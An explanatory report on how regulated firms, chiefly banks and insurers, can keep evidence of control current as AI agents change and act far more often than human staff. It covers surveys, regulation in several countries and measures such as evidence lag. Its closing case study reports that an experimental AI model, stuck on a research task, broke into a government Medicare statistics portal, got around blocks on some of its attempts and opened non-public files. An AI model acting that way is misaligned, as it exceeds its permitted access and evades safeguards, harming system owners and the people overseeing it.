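# Keeping evidence of control in step with automated deployment in regulated organisations

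## What evidence of control is and why automation outpaces it

Evidence of control is the records and test results that let an independent person judge whether an organisation's controls are well designed and whether they worked. A control is a rule, check or technical limit meant to prevent, detect or correct an unwanted event, such as a spending cap on a company card or the monthly comparison of a bank's ledger with its account statements. Banks, insurers, medical device makers and other regulated organisations must show that their controls are effective because their supervisors, auditors and customers cannot watch the work themselves.

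Organisations designed most of their methods for producing evidence of control around human staff and software that changed a few times a year. Reviews take place every quarter or year, testers examine a sample of cases, and managers sign statements. An AI agent is an AI system that plans steps and acts through software tools, with or without a person approving each step. That schedule suits AI agents badly because a single agent may change every fortnight and act thousands of times a day. Most of the public evidence about this mismatch comes from finance. The basic ideas also apply in other sectors, although the terms differ (a device maker more often uses "verification and validation"). However, adoption figures for financial firms are a poor guide to adoption in hospitals or factories.

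### Design, operation and the three lines of defence

Auditors assess a control's design and its operating effectiveness separately. A control is well designed if it would prevent or catch the unwanted event when everyone followed it, and it operates effectively if it worked as designed throughout a period. Suppose an insurer requires managers to approve any claim payment above £5,000. If staff can avoid approval by splitting a £9,000 payment into two halves, the design is poor even if managers review every payment above the limit. If the software makes splitting impossible but a manager lends her password to the team every August, the control is well designed but doesn't operate effectively. Showing that a control worked throughout a period is demanding. A supervisor wants to know about the whole year, so a tester who looked on one day in March needs some reason to believe that the control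 also worked in November.

Who does the checking also matters. Most large financial firms follow some version of the "three lines of defence". The first line is the business teams that run an activity and own and operate its controls. The second is risk and compliance staff, who set standards for the business and challenge it. The third is internal audit, which tests the work of the other two and reports to the board. This separation gives the evidence much of its worth, since a payments team proves little by vouching for its own payments. But every handover adds to the evidence lag, the time between an event, such as a change or a control failure, and usable evidence of it reaching those responsible.

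People who discuss AI governance often confuse policies, logs and test results. A policy sets out what should happen. A log records what a system did, in whatever terms its engineers chose. A test result is a finding, against a stated criterion, of whether the system did what it should have. A firm can have an excellent policy and a complete log but no test result for a control, because nobody has compared the log with the policy.

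### A second person's approval

One of the oldest controls in any finance department requires one employee to prepare a payment and another to approve it before the money leaves. At an imaginary insurer, a clerk receives a garage's invoice for £3,200, checks that the repair belongs to a real claim, and enters the amount and bank details. The payment system holds the payment in a queue until a different user, with authority to approve that amount, opens the entry and approves it. The approver first compares the invoice with the entry and checks the bank details against those on file. The system stores both user names, the time of each action and the amount.

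Some months later, an internal auditor starts by examining the control's design. She reads the rule, follows one payment from invoice to bank (auditors call this a walkthrough), and asks the clerk to try approving his own entry in a test copy of the system, which should block the attempt. She also checks the list of people with approval rights in case somebody has two accounts.

Then she tests how the control operated during the year. She obtains a list of every payment in the year and reconciles the total with the bank statements to check that the list is complete. From roughly 10,000 payments she picks, say, 40. For each one she pulls the invoice and confirms that the approver had authority on that date and approved the payment before its release. Two of the 40 lack an invoice. She asks why, records both as exceptions, and decides whether they look isolated. Her report goes to the board's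 audit committee, and the external auditor may repeat part of the work. If the financial year ended in December, the report might arrive in March, when the earliest payments it covers are fourteen months old.

The log alone would not have been enough for her. It holds a user name and a time for each approval, but the same fields are filled in whether the approver read every invoice or clicked through 300 entries in ten minutes. Generalising from 40 payments to 10,000 also has well-known limits. It is tolerable here because so little changed during the year. The same few people used the same form under the same rule, and there were not very many payments.

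### How often the system changes, and how often it acts

Now suppose the insurer gives the clerk's job to an agent, which reads the invoice, looks up the claim and enters the payment. For payments under £5,000, the insurer also drops the human approver and relies on automated checks, so nobody reviews the £3,200 payment before it goes out. The insurer remains responsible for it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator, expects firms to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have and what controls they need, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*.

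The insurer has sped up two things at once, and they cause different trouble.

The system now changes more often. A clerk may stay for years, but an agent's behaviour depends on a model, a set of written instructions, the tools it can call, the data it draws on and the permissions it holds, and someone can alter any of these in an afternoon. A material change is a change to one of them that could alter the agent's behaviour enough to require new evidence. Suppose the insurer makes one every two weeks. The auditor's 40 payments are then spread over 26 versions of the agent, with one or two payments for each, and even an accurate test that she finishes in early March covers a version the insurer will have replaced before April. A bigger sample at the end of the year would improve the evidence somewhat for the retired versions but hardly at all for the one now running.

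Firms do not always choose when their systems are updated. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of a forum where the Bank and the FCA meet people from industry described limited control over updates that outside suppliers introduce, often at short notice. The minutes give no figure for how often this happens, so they show that practitioners worry about it but not how large the problem is.

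The system also acts more often, so periodic evidence would come too late even if the agent were frozen for a year and every test of it stayed valid. As an illustration, a clerk who enters 40 payments a day and gets one in 200 wrong will make about a dozen mistakes between two quarterly reviews. An agent with the same error rate and 2,000 payments a day will make about 620. The agent is also more likely to repeat the same mistake. If it misreads one garage's invoice layout, it will probably keep misreading it, whereas clerks tend to make more varied mistakes. Members of the consortium said that, across the wider system, speed, autonomy and shared dependencies can combine to produce correlated failures within and between firms, even where the underlying models differ.

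Payment software has handled huge volumes for decades, and auditors have decent ways to check it. They can test an automated check once, confirm that nobody has altered the program since, and conclude that the check worked the same way all year. This shortcut assumes that the program gives the same output for the same input and that the firm knows of every change to it. Conventional software mostly meets both conditions. High volume becomes a hard problem when the system producing it has no fixed behaviour. An agent built on a language model may treat two nearly identical invoices differently, and a supplier may alter the model on its own timetable.

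The remedies also differ. Frequent change requires tests that start when something changes, not on a fixed schedule. Frequent action requires checks that run alongside the actions, or a limit on how much an agent can do before somebody reviews its work. Neither remedy replaces the other. An insurer that retests every new version but then leaves it unmonitored for three months can still miss a fault that only unusual invoices trigger. If it monitors every payment but releases new versions untested, it will discover a bad version after the wrong people have been paid.

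The second line is already showing signs of strain. The Bank of England held three roundtables with banks and insurers in late 2025, and its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that second-line caution may be delaying AI deployments, possibly because of a shortage of people with AI expertise and a wish to be able to demonstrate compliance comprehensively. Several participants thought that traditional model validation, which emphasises how inputs map to outputs, would not be sustainable in its current form as agents spread. Several wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and guardrails around outcomes. These were unattributed remarks from firms that might well welcome lighter validation, and the participants disagreed about whether the caution was excessive. But the complaint is consistent with the arithmetic above, because a review method that takes weeks of specialist time for each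 model cannot absorb a new version every fortnight from each of several hundred agents.

### How far deployment has gone

The most useful count comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey of its kind, which the Bank ran with the FCA and published on 26 October. It drew responses from 196 firms, including banks, insurers and investment firms, and 105 of them completed the full survey, which included the detailed questions about agents.

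Of the 196 respondents, 86% use AI, compared with 75% of 118 respondents in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns against reading much into the rise, because the respondents and the scope of the questions changed. It adds that the results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector.

Of the 105 full responses, 80% had deployed agents, which is about 84 firms, and a further 14% planned to do so within a year. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the breakdown by how much the firms let their agents do:

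- 80% use agents for decision support
- 46% have agents that execute actions within predefined rules
- 22% have agents with conditional autonomy, where a person must approve certain actions
- 2%, or roughly two firms, have broadly autonomous agents that initiate and execute actions with limited human involvement in real time

The groups overlap, since one firm may run several kinds of agent.

By this count, the insurer's payment agent would be rare. No more than 9% of respondents expected to use agents to initiate payments, execute trades or approve customer outcomes, even including deployments planned for the coming year. The figure for automated customer communications was 16%, or 34% with planned deployments. The most common agents were tools for office productivity and for writing code. Coding agents deserve attention even though they work in the back office, because a firm that writes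 software faster will also tend to change its other systems faster, including its controls. The FCA's *The Mills Review* describes firms as moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 94% of respondents to the full survey have firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, and 84% have a central governance or model-risk forum. Human approval and review before deployment were also widespread. Only around half of respondents reported ongoing monitoring after deployment, and the same was true of leakage testing (checks for data escaping through a system) and periodic system reviews. Each of these activities could produce evidence of operating effectiveness once a system is live, but far fewer firms reported them than reported having a policy.

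If 80% of the firms run agents and about 50% monitor their AI systems, then at least 30% must be running agents without that monitoring, however the two groups overlap. But Legal 500 says the monitoring finding concerns controls on data risk, which were more common before deployment than after it, so firms without that kind of monitoring may still watch their agents in some other way. The figures are also self-reported. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports similar findings from separate work by the FCA. Some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who would govern them, and some had no formal process for testing and approving uses, which left gaps in auditability.

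The percentage of firms using AI also doesn't show how much work is involved. The ten respondents with the most AI systems had 43% of all the systems in the survey and 62% of the most material ones. A firm that reports using agents may have one pilot or a very large number of agents in use. According to Chambers in *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services*, panellists at a Microsoft event in London said financial firms were moving from pilots to scaled, operational deployment, though a software supplier's own event is likely to attract firms that are keener to adopt AI.

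Other surveys seem at first to contradict the British one. *Financial Services Industry Shifts from AI Adoption to Governance* (2026), a release from the Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit that works on cloud and AI security, reported in June that 62% of financial organisations had deployed agents. Cybersecurity Dive noted that 93% of those organisations had given their agents some level of autonomy. Both figures are far higher than the Bank's 2%.

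Most of the gap arises because the two surveys use different thresholds for autonomy. The Alliance's 93% covers any level of autonomy, and 93% of 62% is about 58% of all respondents. The nearest British equivalent is the share of firms with agents that can act at all, whether within fixed rules, with conditional approval or broadly. Because those groups overlap, the share could be anywhere from 46% to 70%, a range that includes the Alliance's 58%. Both surveys are consistent with about half of firms allowing agents some autonomy and very few allowing them much.

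The remaining difference probably comes from who answered, and when. The Alliance questioned 340 IT and security professionals around the world between 15 January and 1 March, while the Bank and the FCA collected returns from UK firms. A security engineer may know of agents that the compliance team has never heard of, and a firm writing to its own regulator has some reason to describe its agents modestly. The Alliance's sponsor, Anjuna, sells software for governing autonomous systems, so the survey's conclusion that firms have deployed AI faster than they have secured it calls for caution. The survey's incident figures are harder to attribute to framing. Of the respondents, 20% knew of an AI security incident at their organisation, and another 21% were unsure whether there had been one, which is itself a failure of evidence.

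The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) covers a wider range of firms, including fintech start-ups and firms in emerging markets as well as established institutions. Its reported figures are 52% of firms adopting agentic AI and 81% adopting AI of any kind. The 52% needs checking against the survey's own tables and glossary before anyone relies on it, because "adopting" is a looser word than "deployed" and may include pilots. The figure also depends on the mix of respondents. Cambridge Judge Business School's summary of the results, *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), reports that 53% of industry respondents spend under $100,000 a year on AI yet report high maturity in generative and agentic AI, and that firms in emerging markets report more advanced deployment than firms in rich countries. The summary suggests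 that ready-made tools from a provider may be easier to adopt. A small lender that switches on an assistant inside software it already rents can truthfully call itself an adopter, but it has little in common with a large bank that builds agents into its payment systems.

The British survey is the best of the three for judging whether evidence keeps pace, because its questionnaire separates degrees of autonomy and also covers controls. However, it sampled only 105 firms. All three headline figures count organisations, so they don't show how often those organisations' agents change or how many actions the agents take in a day.

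## What regulators expect firms to be able to show

The insurer's auditor tests payments because the board wants to know whether its controls work. Regulators want to know too, but the evidence they expect from the insurer depends on the country, and sometimes on whether the payment agent legally counts as a "model", a "high-risk" system or ordinary software.

A firm that breaks a rule can be fined. Guidance and supervisory expectations are weaker, but supervisors use them to decide which firms to question and about what. Most of the relevant texts cover governance, customer treatment or technology in general, so firms have to work out what those texts require of an agent that changes every fortnight.

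### United Kingdom

The UK has no separate AI rulebook for finance. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard counts five bodies that produced material on the subject within 18 months, and it summarises the FCA's position as existing rules and no new ones. According to Legal 500, the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee on 13 October 2026 that the regulator was not yet asking for new powers over AI. Firms have long favoured this approach. The Bank of England's *FS2/23*, which summarises replies to a 2022 discussion paper, reports that respondents said existing governance structures and the rules on senior managers were sufficient for AI. Those respondents had an interest in avoiding new rules, and few can have been thinking of today's AI agents.

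Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager has a written statement of the areas they are responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the FCA or the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, can act against the manager personally. The regulator has to prove that the manager did not take the steps a reasonable person in that position would have taken. This duty has no reporting schedule. The manager needs the evidence when something has gone wrong, perhaps years later, and it has to show what she knew at the time. For the payment agent, the evidence has to cover which version was running, which test results she had seen and what she did about any warnings. A report that the audit team wrote nine months afterwards is of limited use to her, because it describes what the firm found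 out later.

The Consumer Duty, which is also binding, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to monitor whether they do. At least once a year, the firm's governing body must review and approve an assessment of those outcomes, which the FCA can ask to see. The duty applies to automated decisions just as it does to human ones, according to TLT's *Automated Decisions, Human Consequences* (2026), a law firm's briefing for insurers. A complete log of the agent's payments would not satisfy the duty, because the insurer would also need to know, for example, whether customers with unusual claims wait longer for repairs now that the agent handles the invoices.

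Besides these two regimes, firms are subject to the ordinary rules on systems and controls. Buzzacott's *The FCA's approach to AI* highlights the FCA rulebook chapters on general organisation, risk control, outsourcing and operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep important services running through a disruption). The July 2026 Mills Review, the FCA's study of AI in retail finance, leaves the senior managers regime and the Consumer Duty unchanged, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*. The law firm does expect the FCA to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI.

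The PRA's supervisory statement *SS1/23*, in effect since May 2024, sets additional expectations for UK banks with permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital. It sets out five principles for managing model risk, the risk of losses or bad decisions from wrong or misused models. The principles are expectations, not rules, but a large bank would be unwise to ignore them. The PRA expects banks to keep an inventory of models, rank the models by importance, have independent staff validate them, monitor their performance and assess themselves against the principles every year. It does not routinely collect the self-assessments but can ask for them.

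The PRA's definition of a model includes systems with qualitative output, so a language model that reads documents and recommends an action can fall within it. The statement covers only banks, so our insurer is outside it. A bank running the same agent could therefore have to validate it as a model, while the insurer relies on its general systems and controls.

### What the FCA found in October 2026

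On 19 October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services: good practice and areas for improvement*. The FCA says the examples come from its engagement with industry, its supervisory work and its AI Lab, where firms develop and test products with its support. Parliament's Treasury Committee had prompted the work by recommending that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

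The FCA's response is more modest. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) describes 20 brief case studies that the FCA calls illustrative and non-exhaustive. They cover AI that a firm builds or buys, AI embedded in other products, and AI that a firm gives staff to support their decisions. The case studies create no new requirements, and the FCA intends to revise them as the technology develops.

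Earlier in the year, the FCA had listed the questions it wanted good practice to address, including how firms test models, monitor outcomes and explain AI-driven decisions. Several of the examples of poor practice concern firms that would have struggled to answer these questions.

The National Law Review reports that at firms that deployed systems before setting up governance, staff had no clear way to escalate problems or challenge decisions when risks emerged. Late governance also leaves gaps in the evidence that cannot be fully filled afterwards. If the insurer appoints an owner for its payment agent in June, she can set tests for the version running then, but she cannot find out what a reviewer would have objected to in February. If nobody kept the February version or its logs, she cannot test that version either.

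In other cases the firm did not change its monitoring when its systems changed. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* mentions this finding in only half a sentence, but it is the publication's most relevant point on whether evidence keeps pace. Suppose the insurer's dashboard counts payments that fail because of a wrong account number. In March the insurer lets the agent correct account numbers by itself. Failures drop to almost nothing, which looks like an improvement. But the change also creates a risk of payments going to the wrong garage, which the daily monitoring misses because those payments do not fail.

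At a firm with no formal approval process, an auditor can perhaps see that an agent is live and works most of the time, but not who accepted its risks or against what standard. She therefore has no criterion for deciding whether an exception matters.

The good examples are more ordinary. One firm used AI to reword its replies to complaints and tested the new wording on a sample of consumers, who found it clearer, before using it. The firm asked a specific question and got an independent answer, so the result is real evidence, but only for that wording. The published accounts don't cover how soon a firm should repeat such a test after changing the model or its instructions. Another firm set up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses, which helps with design but does little for operating effectiveness.

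Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) adds that the FCA wants governance to cover a system's whole life, from design to retirement, and encourages firms to keep inventories of their AI agents. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that boards should receive regular management information, that senior managers should own the risks from the design stage, and that compliance, risk and internal audit need both the expertise to challenge AI and the authority to intervene. It does not specify how often boards should receive the information. It also says that requirements should be proportionate, with less demanded of a firm whose AI has little autonomy and more as the autonomy grows.

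These findings are good evidence that such failures happen, because they come from a regulator with access to firms' systems and no product to sell. It is hard to judge from them how common the failures are, since the accounts of them refer to "some firms" without giving counts, and firms that volunteer for an AI Lab are probably keener on AI than most, and perhaps better prepared.

The FCA's publication is not binding, but the duties behind it are. Because it gives public examples of poor practice, a senior manager whose firm later repeats one will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem. Latham & Watkins expects closer supervision and advises firms to be ready to produce evidence that they meet the FCA's expectations.

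Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, went further on agents when she launched the publication with a speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). According to Legal 500, she confirmed that the existing rules on reporting major incidents would extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. A near-miss causes no loss and often no complaint, so a firm can report one only if its own monitoring detects it. Rusu also called for continuous, conditional assurance of agentic systems.

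On 24 November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page for firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to The Paypers, the FCA expects firms to understand their controls, including how to manage an agent's risks in real time and under stress. An annual test report alone can't show that a firm can do this. Firms should also prepare for customers who use their own agents. They need to establish that the other party is an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do, which requires evidence about a system the firm didn't build or choose.

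### United States

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk that became American banks' single reference point. Bankers know it by the Fed's label, SR 11-7. It asked banks to review each model at least once a year to check that the model was working as intended and that the existing validation was enough. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the guidance.

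The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces a change in guidance, under which each bank tailors its practices to its own size and risks. The guidance covers development, validation, monitoring, governance and products from suppliers. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though smaller banks with many or complicated models may also find it relevant. It excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies describe as novel and rapidly evolving.

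The guidance is also unenforceable, even for the models it covers. The agencies state that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism. The argument about agents therefore matters somewhat less, since bringing them into scope would have given banks advice but no binding duty.

The boundary is awkward in practice. The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. They exclude simple arithmetic and fixed-rule software with no such theory behind it. An American bank might use an agent that reads an invoice, gets a score from a statistical fraud model and then pays, subject to a fixed cap. The guidance covers the fraud model but excludes the agent as agentic AI and the cap as a fixed rule. A validator could therefore follow the guidance carefully on the fraud model without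 checking whether the agent ignores the score.

A bank might read the exclusion as freedom to experiment with other tests and to release a new version without waiting weeks for a validator. Participants in the Bank of England's roundtables complained that validation processes built for credit models suit agents badly, and nobody now expects the bank to use one for an agent. There is a decent argument for this freedom, since regulators who fix a method too early may get years of documents in the wrong format.

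But the general duties still apply, so the exclusion is narrower than it looks. Federal law requires the banking agencies to set standards for safety and soundness, which means running a bank prudently. These standards require internal controls suited to the bank's size and activities, and an internal audit function that tests those controls, reviews information systems and documents its findings. If a bank falls short, its regulator can demand a plan to correct the problem and take action if the bank fails to carry it out. Under this second reading, a bank whose agent misdirects payments would have to show that its controls were adequate, even though there is no agreed definition of adequate controls for an agent.

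The second reading seems to me legally safer, since leaving something out of guidance cannot cancel a duty imposed elsewhere. A bank may choose how to test its agents, but it must still be able to defend that choice to an examiner. The agencies said in April that they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" covering banks' use of generative and agentic AI. Such a request would collect comments without imposing duties, so the standard for agents would remain unsettled even if the agencies issued it promptly.

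Brokers have more guidance. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees American brokerage firms, discusses agents directly in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025. Its concerns include agents that act without human approval, agents that exceed the authority their users intended, and multi-step reasoning that makes outcomes hard to trace or audit. It suggests that firms consider how to monitor agents' access to systems, where to place human checks, how to track actions and decisions, and how to restrict what agents can do. For generative AI more broadly, it suggests logging prompts and outputs and recording which model version was in use and when. The version record would let an auditor identify which version made a disputed payment.

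The report creates no new obligations, but FINRA's supervision rules are binding and apply whatever technology a broker uses. A broker must maintain a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance, test its supervisory controls and report the results to senior management each year. Its chief executive must also certify annually that the firm has processes for maintaining, testing and modifying its compliance policies. A financial group with a bank and a brokerage could therefore run the same agent in both, with one business's texts giving a detailed list of considerations and the other's expressly excluding the agent. Neither set of texts covers insurers, which the individual states regulate.

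### European Union

The EU's AI Act has the most specific evidence duties of any regime here. The duties below apply to high-risk systems, a legal category that depends mostly on what a system is for. In finance, it includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, and those that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. An agent that decides personal loan applications would be covered, but our insurer's agent, which pays garages for motor repairs, would not be, however many payments it made.

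The Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system at work. A bank that builds a lending agent for its own use is both a provider and a deployer.

- **Article 12** requires the system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its life. The records must help people to spot risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use.
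- **Article 14** requires a design that people can effectively oversee. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the tendency to over-trust it, and override or stop it.
- **Article 19** makes providers keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months.
- **Article 26** makes deployers assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep the logs under their control, again for at least six months.
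- **Article 72** requires the provider to run a monitoring system after release, with a written plan, that collects and analyses data on performance throughout the system's life.

Authorities can demand the documentation and logs. For a bank's lending system, the authority will normally be the bank's financial supervisor. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. To avoid duplication, the Act allows a financial institution to meet the deployer's monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in financial services law. The institution keeps its logs as part of the records that law already requires.

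Most of these articles require logs and oversight, not test results. Article 72 comes closest to requiring test results, because the provider must analyse the data and evaluate whether the system still complies, but it leaves the timetable to the provider's plan.

None of the five articles applies yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the listed uses, including credit and insurance. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved that date to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for AI in products under existing EU safety legislation, a category that included medical devices in the original Act, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

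The Act exempts most systems already on the market when its duties start, until their design changes significantly. An agent that its developer revises every fortnight could lose this exemption quickly, or keep it for a long time if each revision is small. Firms will have to decide, before any court does, whether a series of small changes adds up to a significant one.

### Singapore and Australia

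In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published proposed *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* for consultation. The guidelines would apply to all financial institutions and explicitly cover generative AI and AI agents. The United States made the opposite choice about agents five months later.

Under MAS's proposal, boards and senior management would oversee AI risk. Firms would identify where they use AI, keep an inventory and judge how much each use matters by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. They would apply controls to each system from development to retirement, including testing it before release, monitoring it afterwards and managing changes. MAS proposed a 12-month transition from the date it issues the final text. Its guidelines are not law, and departing from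 them is not an offence, but MAS considers how well a firm follows them when it assesses the firm's risk, so a Singaporean bank would have good reason to keep evidence that it does.

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, has binding standards that apply to AI agents, though they were not written specifically for AI. *CPS 230*, its standard on operational risk, took effect in July 2025. Firms must regularly monitor, review and test controls for design and operating effectiveness, with more frequent checks for more important risks. They must report the results to senior management and fix any gaps promptly. These legal requirements cover roughly what the auditor in the payment example was trying to do.

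*CPS 234*, on information security, addresses changing systems more directly. It requires firms to test their security controls through a systematic programme, at a frequency that reflects, among other things, how quickly threats change and how often and how significantly firms change their own systems. An Australian insurer that updates its agent every fortnight but tests the agent's access controls once a year would have to justify that schedule. Because the standard covers only security, it would require evidence that the agent cannot open files it has no right to, but not that it reads invoices correctly.

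### How old may the evidence be?

The regimes contain quite a few numbers, but most of them measure something other than the age of evidence.

| Regime | Who must show what | Fixed interval | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK senior managers regime | Managers show the FCA or PRA that they took reasonable steps | None | Yes |
| UK Consumer Duty | Firms assess customer outcomes for the board, and the FCA can ask for the report | Yearly | Yes |
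| PRA model risk principles | Certain banks show validation and monitoring to the PRA | Yearly self-assessment | Expectation |
| US model risk guidance | Banks manage and validate models other than generative and agentic AI | None | No |
| FINRA supervision rules | Brokers test supervisory controls and report to senior management | Yearly | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems show logs, oversight and monitoring to authorities | Logs kept for at least six months | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
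| MAS proposed guidelines | Financial institutions show MAS how they control AI throughout its life | Depends on risk | No |
| APRA standards | Firms test controls and report to senior management | Yearly review of the security testing programme | Yes |

The most common required interval between tests is one year. An insurer that tested its agent each January would still meet that requirement in December, about two dozen versions later.

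The AI Act's six months is a minimum period for keeping records and does not limit how old a test may be. It may be too short for a conventional audit. If a firm deleted its logs after six months, the January records would be gone by August, before an auditor testing the full year began work the following winter. Banks and insurers usually have to keep records for longer under other laws, but a firm in another sector may not.

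The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, comes closer to a real limit. All but the smallest firms must test the systems that support their critical or important functions at least once a year. DORA also requires central counterparties, which guarantee trades, and central securities depositories, which record who owns securities, to carry out a vulnerability assessment before each deployment or redeployment of relevant software. These firms therefore produce new evidence as often as they release software. But the rule covers only these two kinds of firm, and the assessment looks only for security weaknesses, so it would not reveal that an agent had begun to misjudge loan applications.

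The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified, unless the provider set out the change in advance at the first assessment. Smaller changes don't require a new assessment. The assessment is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, and providers of lending systems carry it out themselves.

The shortest deadlines are for reporting incidents. Under the AI Act, a provider will generally have 15 days to report a serious incident, and less for the most serious cases. APRA allows 72 hours for a material security incident, and ten business days for a serious weakness in security controls that the firm does not expect to fix promptly. Each deadline starts only when the firm becomes aware of the problem, so a firm that takes four months to notice a fault can still report it on time.

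None of these regimes sets a general limit, in days or versions, on how far the evidence about an AI agent may fall behind the agent.

Regulators have good reasons to hesitate. Thirty days would be far too slow for an agent that pays thousands of invoices and needlessly strict for one that books meeting rooms. A firm could also avoid a limit on material changes by calling each change immaterial. But terms like "proportionate" and "regular" give a supervisor little to enforce until something goes wrong. They also give the second line no number to cite when a product team wants to release, so the firm has to set one itself.

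## Measuring whether the evidence keeps pace

A firm that has to set its own limit on how far evidence may fall behind an agent needs to measure the gap, and four measures cover most of it. Evidence lag is the delay in producing evidence, and it grows with every handover. Freshness is whether an agent's latest test is newer than its latest material change. Coverage is the share of agents, or of their actions, that have the required evidence. The assurance backlog is the number of material changes awaiting independent review.

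Coverage is an established term in auditing and software testing, but people use it to count different things. Two firms that both report 95% coverage may not have measured the same thing, so each needs to publish its formula with its figure. The other three terms are working definitions, though similar ones are used elsewhere. Researchers write about "detection latency" and "fresh" evidence, and "backlog" is a common word for queued work.

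### Evidence lag

*Evidence lag = time when usable evidence reaches the responsible person − time of the event*

The event can be a change to an agent or a failure of a control. The formula needs two timestamps, and both are hard to get. Firms often have to reconstruct the time of a failure after somebody has found it. The other timestamp should record when a responsible person had information she could act on, which may be long after a server wrote the log entry.

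A firm can make its lag look shorter by starting the clock when it notices a failure, or by stopping it when it sends a message that nobody reads. The average also leaves out undiscovered failures, which have the longest lags. Suppose the insurer takes one day to find each of nine misdirected payments and 200 days to find a tenth. Its average lag rises from one day to about 21 when it finds the tenth, so better detection makes the figure worse. Recalculating each quarter's figure a year later would correct some of this.

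### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental internal model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. The model struggled to find the figures, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. The portal holds aggregate statistics, and OpenAI says it found no evidence that the model reached individual patient records.

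Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

| Australian date, 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
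| 11 September | Agency staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Agency staff confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 24 September | The prime minister discloses the breach | 97 |

The agent got in when it was still 18 June in the United States, so counting from the US date of the breach to the Australian date of the email gives 84 days.

OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach for most of the first 54 days. It found it while reviewing billions of old training and evaluation runs after a separate incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The June records must therefore have survived. Until the review, OpenAI had a log but no test result, because nobody had compared the log with what the model was allowed to do.

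For the next 29 days, OpenAI knew about the breach but had not told Australia. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about this delay. *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026) concedes that the company should have handled its response better.

A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. If OpenAI had faced the 72-hour limit that APRA sets for material security incidents, Australia would have heard about the breach on about day 57 instead of day 83. The deadline would not have affected the 54 days before OpenAI's team documented the breach.

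The email then went to an address for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public, which agency staff check daily. They read it almost 36 hours after it arrived and took another four days to confirm the weakness. OpenAI could fairly report a lag of 83 days if "usable" means sent, and the agency could fairly report 88 if it means verified.

The email also seems to have been incomplete. It said OpenAI's review had found no evidence of access to credentials, but by the end of September OpenAI was listing credentials among the things the model had accessed, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). Anyone relying on OpenAI's statements would have been wrong about this for more than two weeks after the first notice.

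Services Australia's own controls produced no usable warning of the breach. Albanese said the portal had blocked some of the agent's attempts, but the agent had found a way around the blocks. He wanted investigators to find out why government systems had not detected the breach. If the agency had calculated its average lag from its own alerts in those months, the result would have left out the breach.

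The case involves a developer's experimental model and a public agency, so it is a poor guide to how long a bank would take to notice a misbehaving agent. But any organisation can have separate delays in finding a failure, reporting it and getting someone to read the report.

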